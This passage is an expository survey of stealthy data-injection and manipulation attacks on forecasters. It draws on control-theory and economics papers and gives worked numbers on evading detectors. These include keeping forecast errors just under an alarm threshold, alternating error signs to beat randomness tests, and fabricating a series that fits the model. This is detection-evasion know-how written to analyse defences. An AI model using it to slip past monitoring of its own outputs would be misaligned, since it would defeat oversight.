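These figures are for one kind of test, but Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study what an attacker can hide from every possible test. Their attacker replaces the control input of a linear system, which works like a nudge. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector does better than a random guess. An attack meets a weaker standard, ε-stealthy, if any detector that catches it reliably has a false-alarm probability that shrinks no faster than $e^{-\varepsilon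 k}$ after k observations.

In an autoregressive series, a nonzero nudge cannot be strictly stealthy if Bob knows the environment's equation and the variance of its noise. Alice has to choose the nudge before the noise arrives, so the two are independent and their variances add. If her nudge varies, Bob's prediction errors have a larger variance than usual, and if it is a nonzero constant, their average shifts.

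A person who controls the whole record can be strictly stealthy by inventing and reporting a series that follows Bob's equation, with noise drawn from the right distribution. No test on the reported values can distinguish this series from a real one, although checking a single day's value against an outside source would probably expose it. The attack makes Bob's forecasts useless but doesn't steer them toward any particular value.

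Steering is also harder to hide than spoiling when the attacker uses nudges. For an ε of 0.005, a constant nudge can be at most 0.1 times the noise's standard deviation, while random nudges that average zero can have a standard deviation 0.38 times that of the noise. This is because slightly noisier errors are much harder to notice than errors biased in one direction. Bai and colleagues measure damage by how much an attack increases the estimation error, so their results concern spoiling more than steering.

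*Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) finds that an attacker generally needs to know only how the system's outputs respond to its inputs to carry out the most damaging attack at a given level of stealth.

An attacker who knows which test Bob uses can stay just below its threshold. A misreporter can do this exactly, because she sees the true value before she reports hers. Suppose she falsifies an AR(1) series with weight 0.9, and Bob's alarm goes off when a single forecast error exceeds 3, measured in standard deviations of the noise. She can make every error almost 3, which pushes the reported series towards 30. With the CUSUM test above, she can sustain errors of only 0.5, which limits the series to about 5.

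*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) makes a similar comparison for engineering systems with two measured outputs. It calculates an upper limit on the damage an attack can do without ever raising an alarm. At false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, that limit was at least twice as high under a test that checks each squared error separately as under CUSUM.

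A run of identical errors is suspicious. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds tests of whether the errors look random. These tests force the attacker to alternate between positive and negative errors. If she switches between +3 and −3 every day, the reported series in the example moves by only about 1.6 in each direction.

Russo likewise argues for combining tests that use prior knowledge of the system with tests that don't need it. In one of his simulations, an attacker made small changes to the data, chosen to make the model's errors as large as possible, and a simple test of the errors' variance exposed her. Even with a good combination of tests, Bob can learn only that his equation has stopped fitting. A heatwave or a new competitor could also cause this, so he still has to find out why it happened.

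### When everyone expects manipulation

Some forecasters know that people are manipulating their data and why. Economists have studied how these forecasters should respond and whether the manipulation still works.

In Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers want a high share price, and the stock market forecasts a company's future earnings from a weighted sum of past ones. The managers can raise this year's earnings by b if they give up a larger amount, c(b), next year. For example, they might skip spending that would have kept customers loyal. Investors can't see b. The weight they put on current earnings is

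$$a_0 = \sqrt{\kappa + \kappa^2/4} - \kappa/2$$

where κ is the variance of lasting changes in earnings divided by that of temporary ones. If most changes are temporary, the latest figure carries little information and gets little weight.

Investors understand the managers' incentives, so they work out how much b will be and correct for it. The forecast is then as accurate as it would be with honest earnings. But the managers still have to inflate. If r is the discount rate on the shares and π the fraction of their shares that the managers sell each year, they borrow from the future until

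$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi a_0}{r}\right)$$

Without an interest in the current share price (π = 0), the right-hand side is 1 + r, and the best choice is b = 0.

Suppose that r and π are both 0.1 and κ is 1, so $a_0$ is 0.62. The managers bring earnings forward until the last dollar costs $1.98 of next year's earnings. If bringing forward b million dollars costs 1.1b + 0.5b² million the next year, an invented formula, they bring forward $0.88 million each year and give up $1.35 million the year after. Reported earnings are therefore about $0.47 million a year lower than if nobody had manipulated them, and investors add that amount back.

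If the managers stopped inflating the figure for one year, investors would still assume it was inflated by the usual $0.88 million. They would mistake the accurate figure for a sign of a bad year and value the company about $5.4 million lower. So inflating the figure looks worthwhile to the managers every year, although it fools nobody and makes the company poorer.

Stein argues that the pressure to inflate earnings is weaker at young companies whose future depends on an unfinished product, because their current earnings are a poor predictor of later ones. A low $a_0$ removes much of the reason to inflate earnings.

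Investors can correct the figures completely only because they know how much the managers will inflate them. If some managers inflate more than others and investors can't tell which, subtracting the average leaves some figures too high and others too low. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

### When giving the data less weight helps

In Frankel and Kartik's model, Bob wants to know a person's natural value η but sees only a report,

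$$x = \eta + m k g$$

where k is the weight he puts on the report, g is the person's gaming ability (which differs between people), and m sets how easy manipulation is for everyone. People exaggerate more when the report counts for more. If everyone has the same g, Bob can subtract the same amount from each report and recover η exactly, much as Stein's investors do. If g varies, he can't tell a high natural value from a talent for exaggeration.

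Take their example, in which η and g are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m = 1. The loss is the average squared error in Bob's estimate of η, with his constant set as well as possible:

| What Bob does | Weight on the report | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the weight that suits honest data | 1 | 1 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

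A naive forecaster does no better than one who ignores the data. If he refits after each round of manipulation, the weight he gives the reports goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. That weight fits the data best, but a slightly lower one would still give him better forecasts. A small move away from the best fit adds almost no error, and the resulting fall in manipulation makes every report more informative.

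The lower weight is hard to maintain. When Bob uses 0.59, people exaggerate less, and a regression on their reports gives a weight of 0.74, so a routine refit would undo the benefit. Competition makes it harder still, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses business to one that doesn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that maintaining the lower weight might then require government intervention.

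Committing reduces the loss by only about 9% in this example. When natural values and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is always at least 79% of the weight that refitting reaches. Committing can help far more when people with low natural values exaggerate most. In an extreme case, refitting leads to a rule barely better than ignoring the data, while the best commitment is almost perfectly accurate. The best weight can then exceed 1, because exaggeration has narrowed the spread of the reports and Bob has to widen it again.

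This model has a single report instead of a series, but Frankel and Kartik mention a related result by Bonatti and Cisternas (2019) that involves time. In the 2019 model, firms set prices from a summary of each customer's past purchases, and they learn more about customers when the summary gives recent behaviour less weight than would otherwise be best. The counterpart in an autoregressive forecaster would be a smaller weight on the latest value.

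Whether a smaller weight reduces manipulation depends on what Alice wants. Frankel and Kartik's manipulators gain more the higher Bob's estimate is, so a lower weight gives them less reason to exaggerate. Chen and Zhu's attacker wants one particular forecast, so she may push harder when the weight falls. Suppose the series is at 0, her target is 1 and her objective gives effort a weight of 0.1. If Bob lowers his weight from 0.6 to 0.3, her best single nudge rises from 1.30 to 1.58.

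Even so, his forecast reaches only 0.47 instead of 0.78, and the larger nudge is easier to detect. When nobody is attacking, the lower weight makes his forecasts only slightly less accurate. If the environment's own weight is 0.5, forecasting the next day with a weight of 0.3 raises his average squared error by about 5%. Lowering the weight by the same amount would raise the error more in a more persistent series.
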